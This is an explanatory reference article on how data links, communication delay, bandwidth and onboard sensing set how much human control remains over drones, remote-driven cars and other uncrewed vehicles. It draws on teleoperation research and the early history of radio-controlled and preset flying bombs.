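# How communications and sensing technology set the degree of human control over uncrewed vehicles

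## What does human control of an uncrewed vehicle consist of?

An uncrewed vehicle has nobody aboard to control it. The term covers aircraft, which most people call drones, as well as boats, submersibles, spacecraft, planetary rovers and driverless cars. Armed forces have experimented with uncrewed aircraft since the First World War and now fly aircraft ranging from models that fit in a backpack to jets that cross oceans. A distant person steers some uncrewed vehicles moment by moment, while others follow instructions stored in them before departure. Most combine the two, and the combination can change several times during one trip.

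An uncrewed vehicle is one part of a larger system. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lists three elements in its *Pilot/Controller Glossary* (2023): the aircraft, the control station and the data link, which carries commands out and pictures or readings back. The vehicle carries sensors (cameras, motion sensors and usually a satellite navigation receiver), a computer, and the motors and control surfaces that move it. One or more operators work at the control station. *Survey on Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Networks* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2018) describes the whole system as a closed loop: sensors take measurements, a computer processes them, a person or a program chooses a response, the motors carry it out, and the sensors measure the result. This loop can run entirely aboard the vehicle or through a person at the control station, in which case steering depends on the data link.

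The link has two directions, which can fail separately. In the FAA's terms, the uplink carries commands to the aircraft and the downlink returns the aircraft's status. An operator who loses only the uplink can still monitor the aircraft but can't steer it, while one who loses only the downlink can still send commands but no longer receives its status.

Human crews controlled nearly everything done by the Predator, the American aircraft that made armed drones famous. Schroer (2016), a pilot who flew it, describes the system in *Autonomous Warplanes*. Two people sat in a ground control station. The pilot flew the aircraft, and a sensor operator pointed the cameras and lasers in the turret under its nose. Their commands went by fibre-optic cable to a ground terminal, then by radio via satellite to the aircraft, and the pictures came back the same way. Essentially all the Predator could do without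 its crew was follow a stored route home if contact failed, and even that ability was limited. Schroer adds that it was less automated than most aircraft with a pilot on board.

### Seven tasks

Operating an uncrewed vehicle breaks down roughly into seven tasks: keeping it stable, navigating, avoiding obstacles, finding an object, choosing to act on that object, acting, and calling the action off. A person or a machine can do any of them.

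Machines have taken over the task of keeping a vehicle stable more completely than any other, but how much they do still varies. PX4, a free autopilot program for small drones, has several modes for manual flying. In Position mode, the software keeps the aircraft over one spot when the pilot lets go of the sticks. In Altitude mode, it holds only the height, and the pilot has to correct for wind. In Stabilized mode, it does little more than keep the aircraft level. According to PX4's *Safety (Failsafe) Configuration*, an aircraft in Position mode that loses its position estimate in flight, for instance because satellite navigation fails, automatically drops to Altitude mode, or to Stabilized mode if it has no height estimate either. The pilot then has to hold the aircraft's position.

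In navigation, a person usually picks a series of points and the machine flies between them. A machine can also handle obstacle avoidance, even with a pilot on board. For example, some military aircraft carry a system that takes over the controls if a disoriented pilot is about to fly into the ground. On the Predator, the sensor operator was responsible for finding objects, but software can also search the sensor readings and follow what it detects.

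The remaining tasks, choosing to act, acting and calling off the action, are easy to confuse. Choosing to act means judging that this is the right parcel, rock or vehicle and that something should now happen to it. Acting is the physical execution, which a person who has made the choice can leave to the machine. Calling off the action requires noticing that circumstances have changed and getting a command to the vehicle in time. A person with a working link can do both. A stored rule can do a cruder version of the job, as when an autopilot turns an aircraft back at a boundary that its operator drew on a map before take-off.

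A vehicle can be autonomous in one task and not in another. In the War on the Rocks article *Between a Roomba and a Terminator*, Paul Scharre, a defence analyst and former US Army infantryman, defined autonomy as a machine's ability to perform a task without human input. He argued that the word means nothing until the speaker names the task. A driverless car, for example, is autonomous in driving but not in choosing where to go, because a passenger picks the destination. Scharre also distinguished three ideas that people call autonomy: the machine's relationship to its human controller, its complexity, and the kind of decision it automates. These vary independently. A toaster and a land mine are both simple devices that run without supervision once someone has set them, but the land mine automates a far more dangerous decision.

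There is also no permanent list of which tasks suit people and which suit machines. In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts listed people as better at perceiving patterns, improvising and exercising judgment, and machines as better at responding quickly and applying force precisely. In his later book *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, the MIT engineer Thomas Sheridan calls the list obviously out of date, since sensors and computers now outperform people in several of its categories. Attempts to agree on a replacement have failed, perhaps because the machines keep improving.

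*The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues, 2013) distinguishes what a machine can do unaided (self-sufficiency) from what its owners let it do unaided (self-directedness). Human control depends on both. NASA's early Mars rovers could do more alone than NASA permitted, but a large team of engineers managed them in detail because a mistake would have been so expensive. The paper calls this under-reliance. It calls the opposite error, giving a machine more freedom than it can handle, over-trust.

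### Steering and supervising

In remote piloting, a person elsewhere steers the vehicle moment by moment. In supervisory control, the person sets goals and intervenes at intervals while the machine steers continuously. The supervisor plans the job, instructs the machine, watches it, works out what has gone wrong, steps in, and learns from the result.

A remote manipulator that T. L. Brooks built in Sheridan's laboratory at MIT in the late 1970s shows the arrangement on a small scale. To take a nut off a bolt, the operator moved the mechanical arm to the nut by hand control, recorded the position, and then used push buttons to enter commands to grasp the nut, turn it half a circle and pull. The program repeated these steps until the arm met less than a set amount of resistance when it pulled, which meant the nut was free, and then returned control to the operator. The operator could also interrupt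 the program at any point by pulling the control stick. By then the stick and the arm were no longer in matching positions, so Brooks had to add a separate transition state to reconcile them before manual control could resume.

Human control of an uncrewed vehicle falls on a continuous range from moment-by-moment steering to a long stored program. *Task-Level Authoring for Remote Robot Teleoperation* (Senft, Hagenow and colleagues, 2021) compares the two ends. Direct control lets the operator react at once to a surprise, but it requires constant attention and a fast, stable connection. A program for a whole day's work, like those engineers send to Mars rovers, tolerates a poor connection and leaves the operator free while it runs. However, the programmers have to foresee the surprises, and the robot needs sensors good enough to detect them.

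An aircraft can be well towards the supervisory end of this range and still have a person in charge throughout. Scharre's example is the Global Hawk, a large American reconnaissance aircraft that takes off, lands and flies from point to point by itself. People assign its tasks, oversee the flight and make the mission decisions.

### In, on and out of the loop

Three phrases from military debate describe what a person can do about a particular action. With a person in the loop, the machine waits and acts only if that person approves. With a person on the loop, the machine acts by itself while the person watches and can stop it. With the person out of the loop, the machine acts and nobody can intervene.

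These are Scharre's definitions, and not everyone follows them. Wang and colleagues use "human in the loop" for a vehicle that the ground station controls entirely and in real time, and "human on the loop" for one that shares the flying with its onboard controller. If a drone flies itself but needs a person's approval for every photograph, Wang and colleagues would put the person on the loop. By Scharre's definitions, the person is in the loop for taking photographs and perhaps on the loop for flying. Scharre's definitions are more useful here because they apply to a task rather than the whole vehicle.

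The difference between approving and stopping an action matters most when the data link fails. If the link breaks before a required approval arrives, the action does not take place. An action that goes ahead unless somebody stops it will still take place, because the command to stop cannot arrive. A person on the loop is therefore out of the loop as soon as the link is gone, even though the software has not changed. Even with a working link, the operator needs time to see what is about to happen, judge it and get a command back before the action is over.

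### When contact fails

Because communications links can fail, designers program the vehicle to respond when they do. The FAA defines a lost-link procedure as a set of preprogrammed or predetermined measures that keep the aircraft's operation safe after the link is lost. It requires termination of the flight if nobody can establish a positive link.

For example, when the PX4 autopilot software stops receiving signals from the pilot's sticks, it waits for a set time before treating control as lost. During that time the aircraft keeps flying on the last stick position it received, so the developers want the wait kept short. The aircraft then normally hovers or circles for some seconds in case contact returns. After that, it takes the action the operator selected beforehand, which can be to fly home, land where it is, stop its motors, or switch off all its controllers and perhaps release a parachute.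 If several faults occur at once, PX4 applies the most severe of the selected actions.

The operator can set PX4 to ignore the loss of the link in chosen flight modes, so that the aircraft continues its mission. The aircraft needs a valid position to fly home. Without one, PX4 falls back on landing, and failing that, on a simple descent. Anything that disables satellite navigation along with the radio link therefore also prevents the aircraft from flying home, which is the most useful of its stored responses.

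A lost-link procedure is still a kind of human control, because a person decided before take-off what the vehicle should do. But that person could plan only for what they could foresee at the time.

### The ten-level scale

The best-known attempt to put all this in order comes from Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*. A teleoperator is a machine with sensors and moving parts that a person works from a distance. Their subject was undersea vehicles, and above all the arms and sensors with which such vehicles search for objects and recover them. Divers were reaching the limits of depth and safety at the time, and nobody could build a robot that would do varied underwater jobs by itself. The practical course was to add a modest amount of computing to machines that people still controlled. The scale describes how much of a job the computer does,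 and in paraphrase it runs as follows:

1. The person does the whole job, up to the point of handing it to the computer to carry out.
2. The computer helps by working out the options.
3. The computer works out the options and suggests one, which the person need not follow.
4. The computer selects an action, which the person may or may not perform.
5. The computer selects an action and carries it out if the person approves.
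6. The computer selects an action and informs the person in plenty of time to stop it.
7. The computer does the whole job and always reports afterwards what it did.
8. The computer does the whole job and reports only if the person asks.
9. The computer does the whole job and reports only if its program determines that the person should know.
10. The computer's program determines whether to do the job at all, and whether to report it.

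On this list, the person is in the loop at level 5, on the loop at level 6, and out of the loop from level 7 upwards.

According to *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, Sheridan intended the levels to counter the popular notion that a system was either automated or not. Critics later complained that the scale gave designers no guidance, which the 1978 report was not meant to provide, but others used it as guidance anyway. In 2012 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon on science and technology, reviewed the results in *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems*. It found the US military services spending time and money on definitions of autonomy, and roadmaps that treated the levels as stages for a vehicle to advance through. The board recommended abandoning this approach. It argued that a mission consists of many functions that change over time, some of them running simultaneously,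 and that each can have its own division between person and computer at a given moment, which a single number for the vehicle doesn't show.

A single scale has other problems. Bradshaw and colleagues point out that the order of the levels is not always clear, since a machine can have a great deal of freedom and yet be poor at looking after itself. Levels 7, 8 and 9 differ in how much the person is told afterwards, which has no bearing on who controlled the action. A single scale also implies that the person must lose whatever control the machine gains. Shneiderman (2020) rejects this and treats automation and human control as separate dimensions that can both be high at once. A simple example would be an aircraft that holds its own height and course, leaving its operator free to study the picture and redirect the aircraft at will.

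The Defense Science Board told commanders that people supervise all systems to some degree, so no fully autonomous system exists. That is true if supervision includes choosing the mission and setting its limits beforehand. But the claim does not distinguish a vehicle that somebody can recall from one that nobody can, which is a large difference if the vehicle is armed.

Most of these objections lose their force if the scale describes one task at one moment. A whole flight then needs a table.

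### One flight, three conditions

One example is a generic strike drone under supervisory control. It flies itself between points, but a person must approve any strike, and it returns home if it loses its link. The last column shows a different version of the aircraft, which flies without a link against a fixed location that a person chose before launch.

| Task | Good link | Link broken in flight | No link planned |
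|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping stable | Machine | Machine | Machine |
| Navigating | Person sets and changes the route; machine flies it | Machine flies the stored route home | Machine flies the stored route out |
| Avoiding obstacles | Person, with help from the machine if it has suitable sensors | Machine if it has suitable sensors; otherwise nobody | Machine if it has suitable sensors; otherwise nobody |
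| Finding the object | Person, from the camera picture | Nobody; the search ends | Person, before launch; machine only has to reach the place |
| Choosing to act | Person | Nobody; no approval can arrive | Person, before launch |
| Acting | Machine, on the person's command | Nobody | Machine |
| Calling off | Person, until the action is irreversible | Machine, by turning for home | Nobody, unless a stored rule applies |

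The machine always controls its own stability, so the state of the link does not affect it. The designers made a strike depend on human approval, so if the link breaks, the choice to strike lapses rather than passing to the machine. Had they allowed a strike to proceed unless someone objected, a broken link would have removed the last human check.

Without a link, a person still chooses the target, but may do so hours before the aircraft arrives. Nobody can withdraw that choice if a bus has stopped at the spot in the meantime. The machine would make the choice only if it looked for objects itself and picked one to strike. Scharre placed the limit of the technology at about this point in a 2014 article in War on the Rocks. He wrote that an aircraft without communications could already strike fixed targets that people had programmed in, but that targets of opportunity still required a person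 in the loop.

When a link breaks, a task can pass to the machine, as with navigation, or be left with nobody to do it. When a sensor fails, work can return to a pilot. A cautious space agency can also keep work that its rover could have done. Each of these outcomes depends on some mixture of what the link could carry, what the machine could sense and compute, and what its owners had allowed.

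## How do delay, bandwidth and sensing limit a distant operator?

A distant operator sees the vehicle where it was when the picture was sent, and the vehicle moves further before the operator's command arrives. Adams (1961), in *An Investigation of the Effects of the Time Lag*, analysed this problem for NASA, which was interested in driving a vehicle on the Moon from Earth. If a signal takes a time θ in each direction, an operator at time t sees the vehicle as it was at t − θ, and a command sent at that moment takes effect at t + θ. The operator must therefore steer for a situation 2θ later than the one on the screen. Without help, the operator can estimate that situation only by remembering every command sent in the last 2θ and adding up their effects, none of which are visible yet.

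### Adding up the delay

The signal's travel time is only part of the round-trip delay. The camera captures a frame, a computer compresses it, the link carries it, and another computer decompresses and displays it. The operator's command then travels back, and the motors or steering take time to respond.

Testouri, Elghazaly and colleagues (2025), in *5G-Enabled Teleoperated Driving*, measured most of these parts on an electric Kia driven remotely in Luxembourg over a commercial 5G phone network. They placed a running clock in front of the car's camera, put the operator's monitor beside it and filmed the two together. The clock on the monitor lagged by 202 milliseconds on average, give or take about 50 because the method was rough. A command and its acknowledgement took 47 milliseconds, so the command alone probably took about 23. Together, the video and command delays added up to roughly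 230 milliseconds before the steering began to respond. The steering was usually quick, but the lag between a command and the car's response sometimes reached 750 milliseconds.

The radio network caused little of the 202-millisecond delay. In a separate test, data made the round trip over it in 28 milliseconds. Most of the delay must therefore have come from handling the video at either end, so a faster network would have helped the driver only slightly. A camera that records 30 frames a second can by itself add up to 33 milliseconds. Other networks are slower. *A Neural Network Based Teleoperation for Remote Controlled Vehicles* (2026) reports delays over 4G of about 100 milliseconds from operator to vehicle and 300 back.

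Distance matters once the signal goes by satellite. Radio waves travel at about 300,000 kilometres per second. With one satellite as relay, the picture goes up to the satellite and down to the operator, and the command returns the same way, so the signals cover the satellite's height four times. A geostationary satellite stays above one point on the equator by circling at the same rate as the Earth turns, which requires a height of 35,786 kilometres.

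| Link | Total distance, picture plus command | Travel time | Distance a vehicle covers meanwhile at 100 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct radio over 100 km | 200 km | 0.0007 s | 2 cm |
| Satellite at 550 km | 2,200 km | 0.007 s | 20 cm |
| Geostationary satellite | 143,144 km | 0.48 s | 13 m |

These are minimum times. They assume a satellite directly overhead and equipment that adds no delay, but real equipment can add a lot. The textbook chapter *Data Links Functions, Attributes and Latency* quotes James Poss, a retired US Air Force general, who put the control delay of a Predator flown by satellite at five to eight seconds and attributed it to encryption and relaying. That is one officer's figure, but if it is roughly right, the distance to the satellite accounts for less than a tenth of the delay.

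The distance a vehicle travels during a delay is its speed multiplied by the length of the delay. At 30 kilometres per hour, the Luxembourg car covered 1.7 metres before an event in front of its camera appeared on the operator's screen. Including the slowest steering response brings the distance to nearly 8 metres, and an operator who takes a second to react adds another 8. Testouri and colleagues judged their system safe only below 20 kilometres per hour.

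### What people do when the picture is late

In the early 1960s William Ferrell and Thomas Sheridan at MIT studied how people work a mechanical hand through a delay, using a simple one that moved in two directions and could grip. Most operators adopted a strategy that Ferrell (1965), in *Remote manipulation with transmission delay*, called "move-and-wait". They made a movement without seeing its result, stopped until the picture caught up, and made the next one. *Effects of Time Delay in the Visual Feedback Loop* (Leslie, 1966) reports that the delays were 0.3 to 3 seconds and that eight of the nine operators discovered the strategy independently. They could also have moved slowly without stopping, but this required them to keep track of where the hand would be one delay later, and they found it more frustrating.

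Moving and waiting preserves accuracy at the cost of time. The cost is predictable, because each wait adds about one delay. In simplified form,

T ≈ T₀ + N × d

where T₀ is the time the job takes without delay, N the number of waits and d the delay. A job that takes 20 seconds and needs six waits would take about 38 seconds with a three-second delay, plus a little reaction time at each wait.

Black (1970), in *Factorial Study of Remote Manipulation with Transmission Time Delay*, tested whether this held for a mechanical arm that could move and turn in every direction. He created a 3.5-second delay by running one video tape through two recorders set 26 inches apart, the first recording and the second playing back. Three people stacked blocks, moved a peg from one hole to another and fitted a plate over a peg, with white noise in their headphones so that they couldn't hear the arm move. They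 completed every task by moving and waiting, and completion time again rose linearly with the number of waits. Delay did the most harm in the final positioning, which needed the greatest precision.

An operator can stop and wait for delayed feedback only if the task can be paused. This is possible when moving a stationary block, but not when steering a moving car. In *Determining the Threshold of Time-Delay for Teleoperation Accuracy and Efficiency*, a study of remote surgery, people guided a robot arm along a path. They began to pause between movements, so the experimenters had to impose a pace and a time limit.

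When the pace is fixed, delay quickly reduces accuracy. Leslie describes a test in which Adams had people steer a vehicle remotely at 2.7 feet per second, which is slower than walking. They stayed on course 98 percent of the time without delay and 25 percent with a two-second delay. In Leslie's own experiment, 36 people followed a target that jumped from place to place, with delays of up to ten seconds. For delays much longer than a person's reaction time, doubling the delay roughly halved the fastest pace they could follow.

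Delays of a fraction of a second matter as well, though researchers disagree about how long a delay must be before it harms performance. In *The Effects of Communication Delay on Human Performance and Neurocognitive Responses*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) had ten people steer a simulated robot by joystick with delays from 0 to 500 milliseconds. Average speed and accuracy first worsened significantly between 200 and 300 milliseconds. Scalp electrodes detected signs of extra mental effort at shorter delays, between 100 and 200 milliseconds. Between 400 and 500 milliseconds, neither speed nor the brain signals changed significantly, although steering errors kept growing. Chen and colleagues suggest 400 milliseconds as the maximum allowable delay.

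That limit is tentative because ten subjects are too few to show that speed levels off. Even if it does, driving with a 400-millisecond delay is not necessarily safe. Leslie also cites a 1949 tracking experiment by Warwick in which a 320-millisecond delay cut the time on target by about half and any delay reduced accuracy. The tolerable delay depends on how fast the task changes, so no single limit suits a slow robot, a car and an aircraft.

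### Predictive displays

A computer can predict where the vehicle will be so that the operator doesn't have to. Leslie describes a display that Braisted built in 1963 for driving on the Moon, where signals take about 2.6 seconds to go and return. The display added a small ellipse to the driver's television picture at the spot the vehicle should reach 2.6 seconds later. A computer calculated that spot from a model of the vehicle and all the steering commands of the past 2.6 seconds, so the ellipse responded to the wheel at once. The driver steered the ellipse and let the vehicle follow. Drivers could go at nearly 5 miles per hour with the display on courses that had limited them to 2 without it.

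A predictive display is only as accurate as its model. It can predict how a command will move the vehicle, but it has no information about a rock that is still out of the camera's view or a wheel that has just started to slip. Traffic is harder because the display must also predict how other people will move. *Survey on Teleoperation Concepts for Automated Vehicles* (Majstorović, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022) describes a display for remote drivers that predicts the movement of objects around the car, and another that helps the car reach a safe stop if the connection fails.

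A more thorough remedy is to give the machine more of the job, so that fewer commands are subject to the delay. Hill and Bliss, at the Stanford Research Institute, built a manipulator that people could control at three increasingly automatic levels, the highest using short written programs of movements. Their tests showed an advantage for automation both with direct control and with a three-second delay. This approach, called supervisory control, works here because the machine can adjust its movements using its own sensors, without waiting for signals from the operator.

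A computer that steers a car over a network using video also works from outdated images, so its location matters too. *Nonlinear Performance Degradation of Vision-Based Teleoperation under Network Latency* (2026) examines this case, which earlier research had largely passed over in favour of human drivers. Replacing a distant person with a distant program removes human reaction time but not the rest of the delay.

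### How much data a task needs

A link also has a limit on how much it can carry. The mathematician Claude Shannon derived this limit in 1948:

C = B log₂(1 + S/N)

The most a radio link can carry is C = B log₂(1 + S/N), where C is the capacity in bits per second, B is the width of the radio band in hertz, S is the power of the signal where it arrives and N is the power of the noise there. Suppose the band is 20 million hertz wide and the signal is 31 times as strong as the noise. Then 1 + S/N is 32, and the logarithm of 32 to base 2 is 5, so the link can carry at most 100 million bits per second (100 Mbit/s).

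If the vehicle moves four times as far away in open space, the signal becomes one sixteenth as strong, because signal power falls with the square of the distance. The signal is then only about 1.9 times the noise, and the capacity drops from 100 to 31 Mbit/s. More transmitter power is a poor remedy, since doubling it at the original distance would raise the capacity only to about 120 Mbit/s. Jamming reduces capacity by adding to N, the noise in the same formula.

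Real links fall short of Shannon's limit, and obstacles shorten their range. In *BYON*, Sie, Tao and colleagues (2025) put up a mast on a working farm to control small robots by video, using a band of the same width, 20 million hertz. They measured up to 100 Mbit/s from the mast to the receiver but only up to 20 Mbit/s in the other direction, largely because the mast's transmitter was far more powerful. Live video from the robots has to travel in the slower direction. The signal reached 3.6 kilometres over open ground and about 0.2 kilometres through dense maize.

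The amount of data an operator needs depends on the task. The United Nations telecommunications agency, ITU (2009), estimated this amount for uncrewed aircraft sharing airspace with ordinary air traffic. It compared manual control, in which the pilot moves the control surfaces directly, with automatic control, in which the pilot sends waypoints or a course and height and the aircraft follows them.

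| What the link carries | Data before packaging |
|---|---|
| Live video, five small frames a second | 200,000 bits every second |
| Manual commands in cruise | 632 bits every second |
| Automatic-mode commands in cruise | 152 bits every second |
| Flight plan of 300 waypoints | 55,416 bits, once |
| One waypoint from that plan | 184 bits, once |
| A yes-or-no approval | 1 bit, once |

ITU's estimate does not include the approval; one bit is the minimum needed to distinguish yes from no. A real message also needs an address, encryption and extra bits for correcting errors. By ITU's allowances, these would bring an approval sent on its own to about 1,400 bits. The video uses that much data in seven thousandths of a second, and as much as the whole flight plan in about a quarter of a second.

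Manual commands are small, like automatic ones, and need more data mainly because the pilot has to send them more often: five times a second in cruise and 20 times a second on landing, against once a second for most automatic commands. Remote piloting needs a lot of bandwidth because the aircraft has to send back a picture. In a later report, ITU (2011) put the maximum needed for commands at 10,000 bits per second and the maximum for what the aircraft sends back at 320,000.

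An approval is a small message, but an operator who sees nothing has no basis for giving it. A single still picture might be enough if the object is stationary and easy to recognise, and a slow link can deliver one eventually. A moving object in a crowd may require continuous video, which takes almost as much bandwidth as flying the vehicle by hand.

Limited bandwidth also adds delay. One way to fit video into a narrow link is to send fewer frames, and ITU assumed that aircraft at medium and high altitude could manage with a tenth as many, or one every two seconds. Just before a new frame arrives, the operator is therefore looking at a picture that is two seconds old, even without any other delay. Large pictures also take longer to send over a link of fixed capacity. *FleetAgent* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared ways for a driverless car to report its surroundings over public 5G.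 A set of raw camera images, about 25 megabytes, took 800 to 1,000 milliseconds, while a compact list of lanes, detected objects and the car's planned path, about 40 kilobytes, took 80 to 200 milliseconds.

### What the vehicle has to sense for itself

A car can save data by interpreting its camera images itself and sending the operator a compact list of the objects it detects. If its software misses a child behind a parked van, the child will not be on the list, and the operator has no way to notice. An operator who gives up the images or hands a task to the vehicle depends on its sensors for the information the task requires, which is broadly the vehicle's position, its surroundings and the identity of the objects in them.

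The least demanding step is to send a path instead of steering commands. The operator still watches the road and decides where the car should go, and the car follows that path. Majstorović and colleagues describe a version in which the operator draws the path a few metres at a time, and the car stops at the end of the last piece unless another has arrived. If the link breaks, the car therefore stops without a separate emergency procedure.

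Operators who steer a car directly through a delay tend to overcorrect. They turn the wheel, see no effect and turn it further, and then both corrections arrive. Prakash, Vignati and Sabbioni (2023), in *Vehicle Teleoperation*, simulated a car that instead receives a stream of target positions and headings. The operator aims at a point far enough ahead to cover the distance the car travels during the round trip, plus about one second of driving. At 22 kilometres per hour with a delay of 0.3 seconds, that is roughly 8 metres. To follow the targets, the car has to measure its own movement, but only over a short time. Sensors for acceleration and turning, wheel speed and steering angle were enough to do this through tight corners, slippery patches and gusts of wind, without satellite navigation. A program replaced the human operator and was given the car's true position, so the simulation tested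 the car's sensors but not whether people can aim well under delay.

The car could do without satellite navigation because its errors had only a fraction of a second to grow before the next target arrived. When a vehicle navigates alone by dead reckoning for an hour, its errors grow the whole time. A heading error of one degree puts it 17 metres off course after a kilometre and 1.7 kilometres off after a hundred, a problem for the American Lightning Bug reconnaissance drones of the 1960s. A person can leave navigation to such a vehicle only if it has an outside reference, such as satellite navigation or terrain matching.

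In what Majstorović and colleagues call shared control, the operator steers, but the car overrides any command that would cause a collision. To do this, the car needs to detect little more than objects or free space. Delay remains a problem because the operator still steers in real time. In waypoint guidance, the operator clicks on points in a camera image or on a map, and the car plans its own route between them. Delay is less of a problem with this method, but the car may have to stop and wait for more points, and the method depends on more of the car's software working.

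Identifying an object is harder than locating it or finding free space. A laser scanner can measure that something half a metre wide lies in the road, but whether the car may drive over it depends on whether it is a cardboard box or a concrete block. Majstorović and colleagues describe a scheme for this situation. The car does all the driving, but stops when it cannot tell whether an object blocks its way. A person then looks at the video, outlines the object and marks the area as free or blocked, and the car continues. The person needs a good picture to make this one judgment, but the stationary car can wait several seconds for the answer.

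### A working rule

This reference's own summary of these limits is a working rule: a person can keep a task if the link carries the data it needs, and if delay, likely outage and human reaction together fit within the time the task allows. The second condition can be written as

delay + likely outage + reaction ≤ time allowed

A remotely driven car is travelling at 30 kilometres per hour when an obstacle appears 20 metres ahead. The car needs about 7 metres to stop under firm braking, so the brakes must engage within the first 13 metres, which the car covers in about 1.6 seconds. The Luxembourg car's delay of 0.23 seconds and a reaction time of one second leave about a third of a second to spare. If the picture freezes for half a second just as the obstacle appears, the car hits it.

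A link that is good enough for one task can be useless for another on the same flight. A small multirotor needs corrections to its motors hundreds of times a second to stay level, which no person could make even with no communication delay. Somebody deciding which field a survey aircraft should photograph next has minutes, so even a link through a geostationary satellite is fast enough.

The rule treats delay as a fixed number, but delay usually varies. *Feasibility Assessment of Remote Driving via Latency Analysis* (2026) reviews earlier research which found that remote drivers cope better with a small, steady delay than with one that varies a lot. People can learn to aim ahead by a constant amount, but not by an amount that keeps changing. The average delay can therefore satisfy the rule even when the driver is struggling. "Likely outage" also depends on a choice about what counts as likely,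 since an outage rate that is acceptable when photographing crops may be far too high when passing a school.

A rule about deadlines also fits steering poorly. Steering is a continuous series of corrections, each of which affects the next, so a delay that would be harmless in any one of them can make the vehicle swing from side to side. The time allowed is not always fixed, either. A driver can slow down and a rover can stop, which gives the operator more time when the link is bad. An aeroplane stalls if it slows down too much, but it can circle while its operator thinks.

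Operators also vary in skill. *Identification and Classification of Human Performance related Challenges during Remote Driving* (2025) analysed 183 occasions in Las Vegas when a safety driver in the car had to intervene because of the remote driver's performance. Interventions were most frequent among remote drivers with less than 200 kilometres of experience, whose errors included braking late for traffic signs. A link may therefore satisfy the rule for a practised operator but not for a beginner, and an operator who is tired or watching several vehicles may need much longer than a second to react.

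## Why did early uncrewed aircraft fly mostly on their own?

Until the early 1970s, most uncrewed aircraft that flew out of an operator's sight followed instructions stored before take-off. They carried no computer in the modern sense. By 1916, engineers could keep an aircraft level and on course without outside help, using a gyroscope and a few simple instruments. To steer an aircraft from a distance, an operator also needed a radio link and a way to know what the aircraft was doing. Engineers found it fairly easy to send commands, but they needed another half century to get a useful picture back from a distant aircraft.

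### Flying bombs

A gyroscope's spinning wheel keeps its axis pointing in the same direction. If an aircraft tilts or turns, its angle to that axis changes, and a mechanism can use that change to move the control surfaces until the aircraft is level or back on its heading.

In April 1915 the inventor Peter Hewitt proposed to Elmer Sperry, who made gyroscopes, an aircraft that would fly itself to a target and crash there. Werrell (1985), in *The Evolution of the Cruise Missile*, describes the trial they staged for the US Navy on 12 September 1916. Sperry's son Lawrence took off in a seaplane with a naval officer, Lieutenant T. W. Wilkinson, and switched on the automatic controls. The aircraft climbed to a set height, held a compass course for a set distance and dived, and Lawrence had to intervene to prevent a crash. Wilkinson reported that such a weapon could hit a city but not a chosen point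 within it, and he doubted its military value.

The Navy paid for development anyway once the United States entered the First World War. Pilots made more than 100 test flights in which the automatic controls did most of the flying. Without a pilot, the aircraft usually crashed during or soon after launch. The first successful flight without a pilot, on 6 March 1918, covered only 1,000 yards. That October the Navy launched an empty seaplane set to fly 14,000 yards. Its distance mechanism failed, and observers last saw it flying straight and level out over the Atlantic. It had no radio receiver, so no one could call it back.

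The US Army had its own flying bomb, a small biplane that the engineer Charles Kettering developed in Ohio. It became known as the Kettering Bug. Gyroscopes kept it steady. A small propeller, turned by the passing air, drove a counter taken from a cash register. After a set number of turns, the mechanism cut the engine and folded the wings.

The counter measured distance through the air, which differs from distance over the ground when there is wind. The Bug flew at about 115 miles per hour, according to the *Directory of U.S. Military Rockets and Missiles*, so it took about half an hour to fly 60 miles. In that time, a 15-mile-per-hour wind would carry it nearly 8 miles to one side if it blew across the path, or bring it down about 8 miles short if it blew head-on. The launch crew could allow for the wind they measured, but not for changes in the wind during the flight.

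Few Bugs flew far enough for this to matter. On 4 October 1918, one flew in wide circles for 45 minutes, covering more than 60 miles, and crashed 20 to 25 miles from its starting point. In Florida a year later, 10 of 14 test flights failed, and the longest ended after 16 miles with engine trouble.

Early uncrewed aircraft could barely fly, so radio control was no help. In Britain, A. M. Low demonstrated a radio-controlled flying bomb to senior officers on 21 March 1917. The first aircraft crashed immediately. The second flew satisfactorily for a while, then dived towards the spectators and hit the ground about three yards from Low and his controls. According to GlobalSpec's *Unmanned Aviation*, American engineers had so much trouble with launching and stability that they postponed work on remote control until 1920.

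### Radio control within sight

In 1920 the US Army ordered a gyroscope-steered version of a light biplane, the Messenger, from Lawrence Sperry. It was accurate over short distances, but over longer ones the wind pushed it off course, so Sperry added a radio receiver to let a person correct its course. *From Take-off to Landing, NRL First in U.S. History to Remotely Fly* (Parry, 2010) reports that the aircraft then reached their targets with considerable accuracy. However, a crewed aircraft had to fly within a mile of each one to control it. The Army wanted to attack without risking airmen, so it considered this impractical and later dropped the project.

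At Dahlgren in Virginia, US Navy engineers tried controlling an aircraft from the ground by connecting a radio receiver to an automatic pilot designed by Carl Norden. The operator could move the elevator, ailerons, rudder and throttle, and a pilot on board was ready to take over. On 15 September 1924 the engineers replaced the pilot with a bag of sand. The seaplane took off from the Potomac, flew for 40 minutes, responded correctly to 49 of 50 commands (it missed a right turn) and landed safely. A British team had achieved something similar 12 days earlier.

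The equipment was still clumsy because operators sent commands through a telegraph-code device that moved the controls in jerks. In another attempt without a pilot, in December 1925, the jerks made the seaplane pitch up and down during take-off until it crashed and sank. The laboratory was developing a joystick, but the Navy lost interest and the work stopped for nearly a decade.

These aircraft sent back no picture, so their operators had to watch them directly, from the ground or from another aircraft. This was not a problem for target practice, because anti-aircraft gunners also need to see what they are shooting at. The British introduced the Queen Bee, a radio-controlled target based on a training biplane, in 1935, and the US Navy began using target drones in 1937. During the Second World War, a company founded by the actor Reginald Denny built nearly 15,000 small target drones for the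 US Army. Radio control thus became routine in target practice, where the aircraft stayed close to its operator and losing it hardly mattered.

### Television and preset weapons in the Second World War

A television camera in the nose let the operator steer the aircraft without seeing it. The US Navy's target drones led to wartime "assault drones", which carried a bomb or torpedo. In 1941 engineers put a camera in one of these drones and a six-inch screen in the aircraft that controlled it. In a demonstration the following April, an operator guided a drone through a torpedo attack on an American destroyer from 20 miles away, whereas Sperry's control aircraft had needed to stay within a mile.

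The Navy used the drones in combat only briefly, in 1944. Four attacked a beached Japanese merchant ship, with two hits and two near misses. The ship was an easy target for television guidance because it was large, stood out even in a coarse picture, and couldn't move while the operator lined up the drone. The Navy sent 46 more drones to the northern Solomon Islands, where several failed to reach their targets.

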